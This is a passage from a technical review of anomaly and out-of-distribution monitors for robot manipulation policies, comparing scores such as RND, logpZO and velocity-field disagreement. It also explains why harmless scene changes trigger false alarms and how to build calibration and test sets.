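Whether an object's movement is normal often depends on what the arm is doing. For example, a cup should rise from the table when the gripper lifts it, but not before. FAIL-Detect combines image features and robot state into one vector. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a flow to estimate how probable the objects' movements are, given the robot's state and the task.

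Their monitor first uses SAM2, a program that outlines objects in video, to find the objects involved in the task. It covers each outline with a grid of points and follows the points over a short window of time. The flow then transforms the point positions $x$ in 12 steps, each of which depends on $c$, the combination of robot state and task. If $z$ is the final output, the log-density is

$$\log p(x \mid c) = \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_{\text{task}}\rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{12} \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_{i,c}}{\partial y_{i-1}}\right|$$

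where $y_{i-1}$ is the input to step $i$. The score is the negative of this value. Each task has its own centre $\mu_{\text{task}}$, spread evenly over a sphere, so a movement that belongs to one task can look unfamiliar under another.

Zhou and colleagues trained the flow on 50 demonstrations of each of ten simulated tasks and tested it on three kinds of fault: a gripper that stays open, a gripper that loses its hold, and an arm that moves toward the wrong compartment. Its average AUROC was 0.93, against 0.72 for FAIL-Detect and 0.85 for the best of three large vision-language models. Without the robot's state, its AUROC for the open gripper fell from 0.93 to 0.63, because the object itself does nothing unusual when the gripper stays open. On a real arm, the monitor responded within 100 milliseconds when someone closed a drawer that the robot was about to use or moved the ball it was carrying.

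Those simulated results are probably somewhat optimistic. The simulation took point positions from the graphics software, so the test doesn't include the errors SAM2 would make. The test also contains no harmless scene changes, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor would stop for them.

For the cup arm, the blue mat would not affect the score as long as SAM2 still outlined the cup correctly. The fallen rack would affect it only if the rack was among the tracked objects. A kitchen knife or a hand would have no direct effect, so the builders would need a separate check for forbidden objects.

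### Random network distillation

*Random network distillation* (RND) came from reinforcement learning, where it rewarded programs for exploring new situations. It uses two networks. Engineers give the target network $g$ random weights and never change them. They train the predictor $f_\theta$ to reproduce the target's output on data from successful rollouts. The score is the remaining disagreement:

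$$s(O) = \lVert f_\theta(O) - g(O) \rVert$$

The target's output, meaningless by itself, only gives the predictor something to learn that it cannot predict for inputs unlike its training data.

Römer and colleagues run both networks on features from the policy's own image encoder, which lets them train on little data. They used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and only 10 for each real one. Their predictor has six layers and their target has four, so that the predictor can match the target on familiar inputs. Xu and colleagues also include the policy's planned movements in the input. They needed larger networks on real robots than in simulation to get good results.

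The size of the predictor matters. If it is too weak, its output differs from the target's even on familiar scenes, but if it generalises too well, it may match the target on unfamiliar scenes, and the monitor misses them. RND also gives one number for the whole input, which doesn't show which part was unfamiliar.

### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. If $E$ is the compressing half and $D$ the rebuilding half, the score is

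$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

Engineers train an autoencoder to rebuild ordinary images, in the hope that it will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Subtracting the rebuilt image from the real one gives an error for every pixel, so this method, unlike most other scores, shows where the error is. An operator could see, for example, that most of it is around a rack. However, some autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar objects quite well, especially if those objects consist of familiar edges and colours, so the error can be low even when the input is unfamiliar.

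Autoencoders also work on data other than images. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) applies several of them to readings over time, such as forces and torques. They detected failures in the cabling and screwing tasks, including misaligned parts and blocked targets, with an AUROC above 0.96. Such a monitor might detect the oily cup slipping.

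O'Mahoney and Havoutis tested a related score from a variational autoencoder (one that also assigns a probability to each input) run on image features. Its average AUROC was 0.79, slightly below that of nearest-neighbour distance, and it outperformed the other scores on the slipping pen lid.

### How the scores compare

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores: logpZO, lopO, RND, PCA-kmeans, two estimates of a network's uncertainty, a measure of how curved a flow's path is, a measure of how smooth the planned movements are, and STAC, which checks whether successive plans agree.

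Xu and colleagues simulated four tasks: putting a nut on a peg, moving a can between bins, hanging tools on a frame, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. They ran each task under ordinary conditions and again with one camera raised by 10 cm partway through. With two measures of accuracy, this gave 16 comparisons. LogpZO came first in nine or ten (the paper gives both numbers), STAC in four, RND in two and PCA-kmeans in none. STAC was slow, taking 1.45 seconds per step, and usually raised the alarm after a successful attempt would have finished.

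On a real two-armed robot, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The changes included a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and a green cleaning cloth in place of the white and grey ones used in training. LogpZO came first in 7 of 12 comparisons. Each test used only 20 to 50 rollouts, so small differences in score mean little.

Xu and colleagues report an average best balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Those figures use the best score in each setting, which a builder couldn't know beforehand, so anyone who commits to one score should expect somewhat lower accuracy. They also conclude that learned scores generally outperform scores that need no training. But the only distance score they included was PCA-kmeans, so we can't tell from their results how logpZO compares with Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

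*SAFE* (2025) tests those scores on vision-language-action models, which are large policies that follow written instructions and can attempt many tasks. The results below are AUROCs averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, first on tasks used to fit the scores and then on new tasks.

| Score | Tasks used for fitting | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, comparing feature directions | 0.81 | 0.74 |
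| Nearest neighbour, ordinary distance | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| PCA-kmeans | 0.64 | 0.58 |

These versions are not pure novelty scores, because they also use failed rollouts. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets up its distance baselines in the same way, subtracting the distance to failed examples from the distance to successful ones:

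$$s(z) = d(z, \text{successes}) - d(z, \text{failures})$$

An unfamiliar scene equally far from both groups then scores about zero, whereas a pure novelty score would be high. Builders who have recordings of failures may well prefer this version, but its results aren't a reliable guide to how a score fitted only to successes will perform.

Römer and colleagues compared three scores built without failed rollouts. LogpZO had an average balanced accuracy of 0.69, RND 0.67 and PCA-kmeans 0.61. RND raised correct alarms much earlier than logpZO, after an average of 18% of the maximum rollout length rather than 35%. It also left a wider gap between successful rollouts in unfamiliar scenes and failed rollouts in familiar ones. Early alarms are not always a good sign, though, since *PREFAIL* (2026) notes that existing novelty-based methods tend to flag rollouts as failures too early.

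PCA-kmeans does badly in most of these comparisons. The order of the other scores changes with the policy, the features and the tasks, so a builder can't rely on a published ranking to choose one. Nearest-neighbour distance is a reasonable first choice because it needs no training, and a more complicated score is worth using only if it does better on the builder's own test scenes.

### Choosing the features

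In O'Mahoney and Havoutis's tests, changing the features mattered more than changing the scoring formula. They applied the same nearest-neighbour calculation to two layers of the same policy. The average AUROC was 0.82 with features from the image encoder and 0.57 with features taken after the language model. On one benchmark, the features taken after the language model gave only 0.31, so failed rollouts usually looked more familiar than successful ones.

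Raw pixels are rarely a good choice for distance scores. A 224 by 224 colour image of a cup on a table has 150,528 pixel values, most of them from the table. Dimming the lights changes nearly all of these values, while a crack in the cup changes a few dozen, so the harmless change can get the higher score.

*A general vision encoder*, such as CLIP or DINOv2, is trained on large collections of images unrelated to the robot. It gives similar features to images with similar content. Agia tested CLIP as an alternative to the policy's encoder and expected this to make distances easier to interpret. The encoder also stays the same when the builders retrain the policy, so the stored features remain valid. But it may respond strongly to a patterned tablecloth that makes no difference to the task.

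*The policy's own encoder* produces the features from which the policy chooses its movements. Römer and colleagues argue that unusual features predict failure better than unusual images do. If the policy has learned to ignore table colour, its encoder may give the blue mat and the bare wood similar features. But the cup arm's demonstrations all show bare wood, so nothing in them trains its encoder to ignore table colour. The encoder may also discard things that matter for safety, such as a knife that never affected any demonstrated movement. When the builders retrain the policy, they must also refit the monitor.

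A layer that works badly for distance scores can still contain useful information. *SAFE* trains small networks on final-layer policy features from both successes and failures, and they reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.78 on new tasks. Perhaps those features separate success from failure in a way that distance to past successes doesn't capture.

*Object positions and robot state* leave out texture and lighting. They are easy to understand because each number refers to something specific, such as the cup's position or the angle of the elbow. But the monitor has no information about objects outside its list, and it depends on another program to find those on it. Xu and colleagues found a different problem when mixing robot state with image features: their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

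Keeping separate features for each part of an image can show where a scene has changed. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) divides each frame into patches and records the average and spread of their features across successful demonstrations. At run time, the method matches the new patches to the stored ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, a calculation known as optimal transport. It uses a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which scales each feature by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations between features. In the cup example, the patches around the fallen rack should be far from their matches, even if most of the picture looks ordinary.

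### A density tool for a shop robot

In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to move bags of crisps from a box to a supermarket shelf. They also built a tool that measures how far the robot's posture is from those in its training data. The tool's input is 17 numbers: seven joint values for each arm, an open-or-closed value for each hand, and one value for the waist.

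The tool passes these numbers through the part of the policy that encodes the robot's state, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the results. Its score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component:

$$d(z) = \min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

It also reports how unusual each joint is, so an engineer can see, for example, that the left elbow accounts for most of a high score. Two thresholds, taken from the distances in the training data, divide postures into familiar, mildly unfamiliar and severely unfamiliar.

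Sala Sisó and colleagues write that this score separates harmless variation in the joints from real departures from the demonstrations, because postures that differ only in ways already common in the demonstrations get low scores. The low scores follow from the formula, but the team did not test whether the high-scoring postures were harmful. They report no set of postures labelled harmless or abnormal, and no false-alarm rate. Their experiments count how often the robot put a bag on the shelf.

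Those experiments give some reason for doubt, because unfamiliar postures did not reliably go with failure. Success rose from 16 to 21 out of 50 after the first round of further training on the robot's own attempts, then fell to 11 after the second. The tool showed that the retrained policies had moved away from the original demonstrations, and Sala Sisó and colleagues use this drift to explain the fall. But they also describe it in the first retrained policy, which did at least as well as the original. With only 50 attempts each, the rise could be due to chance.

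The tool also has no camera input, so the mat, the knife and the fallen rack would change its score only if they led the policy to move the cup arm into an unusual position. It might be a useful addition to a camera-based monitor, particularly because it can identify the joint responsible.

### Data, cost and location

The table compares scores fitted the usual way, to one feature list for the whole observation. Distance and density scores can also locate a change if builders fit them separately to each image patch or joint, but this multiplies the storage and work.

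| Score | Data needed | Run-time cost | Locates the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | More frames than features, or PCA first | Very low, whatever the number of frames | Only if fitted by patch or joint |
| Nearest neighbour | Enough stored frames to cover ordinary operation | Grows with the number of stored frames | Only if fitted by patch or joint |
| PCA with k-means | Enough frames to form stable groups | Very low, for example 64 distances | Only if fitted by patch or joint |
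| Kernel density | Many frames, and few features | Grows with the number of stored frames | Only if fitted by patch or joint |
| Flow matching (logpZO) | Successful demonstrations to train a network | One network pass, 0.03 to 0.04 seconds in Xu and colleagues' tests | No |
| Robot-conditioned flow (RC-NF) | 50 demonstrations per task in Zhou and colleagues' tests, plus object outlines | Object tracking and a flow, under 0.1 seconds in total | No, but it covers only the tracked objects |
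| Random network distillation | 10 to 50 successful rollouts in Römer and colleagues' tests | Two network passes | No |
| Reconstruction error | Enough ordinary data to train an autoencoder | One network pass | Yes, by pixel or sensor, if it rebuilds the raw input |

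## Why permitted scenes raise false alarms

All of these scores compare a new observation with recordings of earlier ones. They don't use the task's written rules, so a permitted scene can score high just because the recordings contain nothing like it. This can happen for several reasons, which need different remedies.

### Rare scenes and forbidden scenes

A density score measures how often the training data contained something similar. Suppose the cup arm has 500 demonstrations, of which ten show a black cup and twenty show the sleeve of an operator who stood too close. Other things being equal, a black cup then gets a higher novelty score than a sleeve, although the rules allow black cups and forbid people within reach. A more accurate density model would not correct this ranking, because black cups really are rarer than sleeves in the training data.

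Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain the problem with Bayes' rule. A builder wants to know how likely it is that an input $x$ comes from some other source than the training data. Up to a constant, that probability is

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

A density model estimates how common a scene is in the recordings, which is only the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator is how common the scene is among abnormal scenes. A black cup and a kitchen knife might be equally rare in the recordings, so a density model would score them the same, even though knives are much more common among abnormal scenes.

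Li and colleagues also give an example with a single feature. Ordinary inputs average 0 and abnormal ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density model that best fits the ordinary data is centred on 0, so it gives an ordinary input at −2 the same score as an abnormal one at 2. A model centred far to the left fits the data very poorly but detects better, because its score rises from left to right. But to choose that model, the builder has to know which side the abnormal inputs are on.

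### Gaps between familiar combinations

The rules for the cup arm might allow five cup colours, six areas of the table, four kinds of lighting and three table coverings. That makes 360 combinations, and fifty demonstrations can cover at most fifty, or about 14%. Most permitted combinations are therefore missing from the recordings, even if every colour, area, kind of lighting and covering appears in at least one.

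A Gaussian model can fill such gaps if the features vary independently, but people often record demonstrations in batches. Suppose the operator used dark cups on the left of the table and light cups on the right. Position and colour might then have a correlation of 0.95. If both features have a standard deviation of 1, a cup one unit lighter than average and one unit to the right of the average position has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.0. The same cup one unit to the left of the average position has a distance of 6.3, although neither its colour nor its position is unusual.

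Shuffling the conditions between recordings would remove most of this correlation without more demonstrations. It would help a nearest-neighbour score less, because that score still needs a stored frame close to the new combination.

### A feature that barely varied in training

The Mahalanobis distance divides each feature by its spread in the training data, so a feature that hardly varied gets a very large weight. Suppose the cup arm's monitor uses only two independent features, cup position and background brightness, both with an average of zero. The spread, or standard deviation, is 1 for position and 0.1 for brightness, because the operator recorded every demonstration under the same lamp. The score is

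$$s = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{position}}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{brightness}}{0.1}\right)^2}$$

Suppose someone opens the curtains and puts the cup slightly to one side, at (0.5, 0.6). These changes are permitted, but the scene scores 6.0. In an abnormal scene under the usual lamp, the cup hangs over the edge of the table, at (4, 0), and the scene scores 4.0. Because the permitted scene scores higher, no threshold can let it pass and still stop the arm for the abnormal one.

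The builders then record more ordinary scenes at different times of day, which raises the brightness spread to 0.5, and they refit the score.

| Scene | Position | Brightness | Score with brightness spread 0.1 | Score with brightness spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curtains open (legal) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Cup over the edge (abnormal) | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Smeared lens (abnormal) | 0 | 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

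A threshold of 3 now separates the curtains from the overhanging cup. However, the refitted monitor misses a smeared lens that brightens the background by one unit, because refitting lowers the smeared-lens score from 10 to 2. A threshold of 1.6 would catch all the abnormal scenes in the table and still pass the curtains. But if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, about 28% of ordinary frames would exceed that threshold, compared with about 1% for a threshold of 3.

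Li and colleagues found the same trade-off in image classifiers. They applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features of four networks trained on ImageNet. Keeping only the feature combinations that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed those unfamiliar images to choose the combinations, and in one network the best choice for one set made detection worse on two others. In another test, they gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with one that weights every feature equally. As they did so, the model fitted the training data less well, but detection steadily improved.

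For the cup arm, a separate lens check seems better than using one brightness feature for both jobs. The builders could measure image sharpness, for example, and leave the novelty score tolerant of daylight.

### Backgrounds in whole-image features

Many networks reduce an image to a single feature list that mixes the table, the walls and the cup. Suppose a network divides the image into 196 patches and averages their features. The blue mat covers 98 patches and changes each by one unit, so the average moves by 0.5. The fallen rack changes ten patches by three units each, so the average moves by 0.15. The mat gets the higher score because it covers more of the image, even though the rack changes each patch it covers by more.

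Collecting more examples of the mat would help with that mat and perhaps similar ones, but not with the next unfamiliar object left at the back of the table, such as a fruit bowl. Builders can reduce the problem by cropping the image to the part of the table used for the task, but they then need another way to detect a person approaching from outside the crop.

### Faster and slower rollouts

Some monitors compare each moment of a rollout with the same moment in earlier rollouts. Suppose the demonstrations reach the cup after four seconds and lift it after five. A slightly slower policy is still reaching at 4.7 seconds, when the cup in the demonstrations is already near the gripper's palm. The monitor may raise an alarm even though every pose is familiar. A nearest-neighbour search over all stored frames avoids this, unless its input includes speed or several successive images.

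Slower rollouts also contain more frames, and each extra frame is another chance for a score to exceed the threshold. If each ordinary frame independently had a 0.05% chance of exceeding it, a 200-frame rollout would raise a false alarm about 10% of the time and a 400-frame rollout about 18%. Neighbouring frames are usually similar, so the real increase is probably smaller.

Builders can compare frames by task stage, such as reaching or releasing, instead of by elapsed time. But a monitor that ignores time can't detect an arm that has stalled in a familiar pose, so each stage still needs a generous time limit.

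### Abnormal scenes with familiar features

Monitors also commonly miss abnormal inputs. Nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs almost completely overlapped with those of cats. The cup policy's encoder could fail to capture the features that distinguish a knife for the same reason.

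Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* that OOD methods use the data distribution as a stand-in for errors and may overlook critical situations. Their monitor measures the distance to the nearest demonstration, but it also uses a failure classifier trained on the moments just before people intervened.

Density models of images can fail even more badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow rated the house numbers as more likely than new animal and vehicle photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, where lower means more likely. Each image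 has 3,072 colour values, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per image.

The same thing happened with several other pairs of datasets and with two other kinds of generative model. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the images of animals and vehicles.

Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two parts of the flow's log-density separately. The position in the Gaussian cloud made house numbers slightly less likely, as it should, but the correction for stretching raised their likelihood by more. The correction was not the whole explanation, because the problem remained in flows that apply the same correction to every image. For those flows, they could explain the result with the means and variances of the two datasets and the shape of the model. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly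 when the unfamiliar images are "simpler" than the training images.

In a Gaussian with many features, a simple input can get too good a score. With 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical observation is about 10 units from the average. The density at the average is about $e^{50}$ times higher than at a typical observation, but almost no real observations fall near the average. A featureless picture from a covered lens might land close to it and be scored as extremely ordinary. The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness.

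Smeared lenses could cause similar trouble. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), a flow's log-likelihood detected photographs corrupted by effects such as blur and fog with an average AUROC of only 25.8%. The model therefore usually assigned a higher likelihood to a corrupted photograph than to an intact one.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in many kinds of images. Changing the flow's layers made it learn more about what the images show and improved detection. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, report that adding an attention mechanism lets flows detect outliers reliably. According to *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019),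 Nalisnick and colleagues proposed testing whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In the Gaussian example, this test would reject an observation at distance 0 because ordinary ones lie near 10. Li and colleagues object that "typical" has several definitions, which can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

FAIL-Detect and RC-NF run their flows on features or tracked points instead of raw pixels, so they may be less affected. A builder can check this in a few minutes by covering the lens, smearing it and pointing the camera at a blank wall. If the novelty score doesn't rise, the monitor needs a separate image-quality check.

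### Image benchmarks that accept harmless changes

Image researchers distinguish *semantic shift*, in which a picture shows a kind of thing the classifier never learned, from *covariate shift*, in which only the appearance changes, as with a new camera angle or different lighting. Many older benchmarks either left out images with covariate shift or counted them as OOD and so rewarded detectors for false alarms.

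*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) instead counts covariate-shifted images of familiar classes as in-distribution, and its three benchmarks follow this principle. In one, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, and the detector should accept chest X-rays from two other sources but reject bone X-rays and CT scans. In another, the classifier learns handwritten digits, and the detector should accept photographed house numbers, because they still show digits, but reject letters and clothing. On the digit benchmark, an established detector's scores failed to separate the images it should accept from those it should reject.

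To reduce false alarms, they propose a score called SEM, which compares the density of all the features $x$ with the density of the style features $x_n$:

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

The style features are the averages and standard deviations in the network's first layer, which mainly reflect colours and textures. Unlike a novelty score, SEM is high for familiar inputs. Suppose the blue mat has a log-density of −20 for all features and −16 for style, while the fallen rack has −12 and −2. The full density alone makes the mat look more abnormal than the rack. SEM subtracts the style log-density from the full one, giving −4 for the mat and −10 for the rack, so it correctly ranks the rack as more abnormal.

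SEM did significantly better than existing detectors on all three benchmarks, but its formula assumes that style and meaning vary independently. SEM also discounts a smeared lens for the same reason it discounts a mat. If the smear has log-densities of −18 and −17, its SEM score is −1, so it looks more familiar than the mat.

Out-of-distribution benchmarks mostly count an altered image as in-distribution if it still shows a familiar kind of object. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) says that a blurry dog should still be recognised as a dog. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tests its method with corrupted photographs, artistic renderings and natural variations, all counted as in-distribution. But a robot that can't judge distances through a blurred lens should stop, even if the objects in view are familiar.

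*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a stricter alternative, failure detection, which counts a covariate-shifted image as in-distribution only if the classifier classifies it correctly. This in-distribution label corresponds to a benign variation, whereas the full-spectrum label is closer to a legal one. *ImageNet-OOD* also found that every detector tested reacted to covariate shift, so a method developed on older benchmarks is likely to react to the mat.

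### Do OOD detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that small changes to these detectors can't solve the problem. A distance score measures whether the features are unusual, and an uncertainty score measures whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain. Neither score measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Li and colleagues tested whether larger networks learn features that better separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, using models up to the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale data. To estimate the best possible result, they trained a linear classifier on features from both kinds of input. Even with access to both, its AUROC on their hardest comparison was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, and real detectors did worse. They call this gap irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might find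 differences that a linear one misses.

Another approach is to train with examples of unfamiliar inputs. In their tests, this improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images with harmless changes. A robot builder can avoid this loss of accuracy by training a separate monitor and leaving the policy unchanged. Choosing the examples is harder. When Li and colleagues used cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", their network detected bottles and cans but not hamsters or mice. The cup arm's builders have an advantage because their written rules already list many of the things the monitor must catch. They can photograph hands, knives and fallen racks, but this doesn't ensure that the monitor will catch hazards nobody listed.

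Other researchers train several copies of a model and measure how much their predictions differ. Li and colleagues argue that the copies converge as the training data grow, so the differences eventually disappear even for inputs from another distribution. This is a serious objection if the aim is to detect novelty. But if the copies agree because the policy has learned to handle a new tablecloth, the monitor should not raise an alarm. For a robot, it matters most whether the copies also agree when they are about to fail.

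### A test on generalist robot policies

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tested both novelty and disagreement scores on robots. The robots' policies can attempt many tasks and produce movements by flow matching. They turn random noise into an action chunk in ten steps, using a learned *velocity field* that gives the direction of change at each step.

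Their proposed score, *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD), uses two copies of the policy. They fine-tune both from the same starting network, with the data in a different random order. At several points along the acting policy's path from noise to movement, they compare the directions the two copies give:

$$u(o) = \sum_k \frac{s_k}{1-s_k}\, \Delta s_k\, \lVert v_1(x_k, o) - v_2(x_k, o) \rVert^2$$

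Here $o$ is the observation, $x_k$ is the partly formed action chunk, $s_k$ is its progress along the path, from 0 to 1, and $\Delta s_k$ is the spacing between points. The weight is 0.25 at $s = 0.2$ and 4 at $s = 0.8$, so disagreement counts more once little noise remains. The monitor averages the result over eight action chunks.

They compared VFD with four other scores:

- **logpZO** applies the flow-matching novelty score to the policy's internal features.
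- **RND-OE** applies random network distillation to the same features.
- **STAC** checks whether successive planned movements agree.
- **ACE** measures how widely the policy's possible movements are spread.

The real-robot test used one arm and three tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on others, and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. The policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task. Römer and colleagues added unfamiliar background objects, such as fruit or a pan, and recorded 152 rollouts, of which 85 succeeded. They set each threshold from ten successful rollouts per task in familiar scenes, so that about one in ten of those rollouts would exceed it.

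| Score | Failures detected (true-positive rate) | Successes without an alarm (true-negative rate) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| RND-OE | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| STAC | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| ACE | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| VFD | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

LogpZO raised an alarm in about half of the successful rollouts and RND-OE in about 60%, although the policy had coped with the new objects. If the rules permit fruit and pans in the background, these were false alarms on harmless changes. VFD interrupted 13% of the successful rollouts, but it missed 40% of the failures, including 70% of the failures in the drawer task.

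With 85 successes and 67 failures, these rates imply roughly 43 false alarms and 7 missed failures for logpZO, compared with 11 and 27 for VFD. Switching to VFD would avoid about 32 false alarms but miss 20 more failures. At these thresholds, the switch is worthwhile only if a missed failure is less than about 1.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. That might be true for a plastic bowl but not for a glass one. LogpZO also raised its correct alarms earlier, after 14% of the maximum rollout length on average, compared with 51% for VFD.

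The simulated tests used 1,800 LIBERO-Plus rollouts across six kinds of change. The policy succeeded in 79% of the original tasks. The table gives its success rate after each change and the share of successful rollouts that raised no alarm.

| Change | Policy success | logpZO | RND-OE | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 34% | 32% | 22% | 54% |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 31% | 33% | 66% |
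| Arm's starting pose | 39% | 49% | 46% | 65% |
| Background | 55% | 33% | 33% | 60% |
| Lighting | 60% | 27% | 29% | 66% |
| Object layout | 64% | 50% | 43% | 77% |

The novelty scores detected nearly every failure, but mainly because they raised alarms almost everywhere. From these rates, logpZO must have fired in roughly 88% of the rollouts with a moved camera and 84% of those with different lighting. Yet the policy succeeded almost twice as often under the lighting changes. VFD did better on every kind of change, though it still interrupted about a third of the successes overall. (A seventh kind of change, reworded instructions, left too few successes for a useful test.)

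The third test, Push-T, contained no unfamiliar scenes. The policy succeeded in 20% of the rollouts, and RND-OE detected 15% of the failures. VFD, which measures disagreement between copies, detected 38%, so it also missed most of the failures.

VFD adds 89 milliseconds to the 170 milliseconds the real robot's policy takes to plan a movement. Comparing the copies at only one point, for one action chunk, reduces the added time to 32 milliseconds but lowers balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.70. Using four copies raises balanced accuracy to 0.78 but adds 251 milliseconds. Builders who can't train a second copy can add random noise to the first one's weights, which gave a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

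The score can also help people decide what to demonstrate next. Römer and colleagues asked for more demonstrations of the tasks and starting scenes on which the copies disagreed most. Average success on the three real tasks was 47%, compared with 39% for the next-best way of choosing the same number of demonstrations. This could be useful for permitted variations that the policy doesn't yet handle, such as the glass cup.

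The study counts policy failures as positives and doesn't include forbidden scenes in which the policy succeeds. Two copies of the cup policy might predict the same movement past a kitchen knife or a person's hand. The resulting low VFD score would not justify continuing, so the builders would still need a check based on the written rules.

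## Building calibration and test sets with three kinds of case

Römer and colleagues could count false alarms for fruit and pans only because they had put those objects on the table. The test set therefore needs normal, legal and abnormal cases, and builders should not use it until they have chosen both the score and the threshold. The calibration set needs mostly cases in which the robot should continue, because builders use it to limit alarms on those cases.

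### List what may vary

Anything the written rules don't specify is a possible legal variation. For the cup arm, this includes the cup's colour and the lighting.

The same change can be harmless in one task and abnormal in another. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, moving a metal part by less than 3 cm counts as a failure, because the robot follows a fixed path and polishes the part badly if it has moved. A cup policy should be able to handle a 3 cm shift.

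Published catalogues of scene changes can help builders find gaps in their rules. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) describes 12 categories of change to simulated tasks and tests six policies on them in about 196,000 attempts. One policy, π0.5, succeeded in 97.2% of attempts without changes. Its success rate fell to 85.4% when the target object had a deformed shape, and to 70.9% with distracting objects, such as one of the same colour or one standing where the target used to be. It fell to 45.5% when the starting state had changed, for example because a container was closed, and to 20.5% with outdated camera images.

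The cup arm's rules exclude an upside-down cup, but they don't cover the camera. The builders should add a rule that every camera must deliver a clear, current image. A smeared lens or frozen image would then count as abnormal even if everything on the table is normal.

### Generate legal variants and check that each is feasible

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate variants of 200 simulated household tasks, such as taking an object from a crowded table without toppling anything. For each task, they recolour the target object, reword the instruction, move the objects, or put the table in a different room. They make only one change per variant, so they can attribute any drop in performance to that change. The goal and the safety rules stay the same. With the original tasks, this gives 1,000 fixed scenarios.

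A variant is useful only if the robot can still do the task. When Peng and colleagues place objects, they check that the arm can reach them, using a database of 1,547 tested grasps for 221 objects. They also check the starting scene against the safety rules, so that no attempt begins with a rule already broken. If a variant fails this check, they replace it with another of the same kind, because otherwise the set would have the fewest examples of the changes that are hardest to generate. The accepted positions probably still lean towards the easy middle of the table, so builders should record how many variants they rejected and why.

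An arm may be able to reach an object but not finish the task. For example, a mug may be easy to grasp but too wide for the rack. For the cup arm, the operator's test in the labelling rule is stronger than checking reach, because a person has to steer the arm through the whole task without hitting anything. If the operator can't, the scene isn't a legal variation, but the builders can keep it as an abnormal case.

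Changing one thing at a time leaves out most of the 360 permitted combinations of cup colour, position, lighting and table covering. After the single changes, the builders could check another 20 or 30 combinations picked at random.

### Stage the abnormal cases

The builders can stage abnormal cases by breaking each written rule at least once. They might knock the rack over, fill every slot, lay the cup on its side, put a jug in the arm's path, or cover the lens. Some cases should be subtle, such as a rack 3 cm from its marks when the rules allow 2 cm. Otherwise, a monitor that detects only obvious violations could score very well.

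Nobody should put a real hand in front of a moving arm to collect these cases. The builders can use a mannequin's hand and a blunt plastic knife, or keep the arm still while the policy computes movements. They should record which props they used, since a monitor may respond differently to a mannequin's hand than to a real one.

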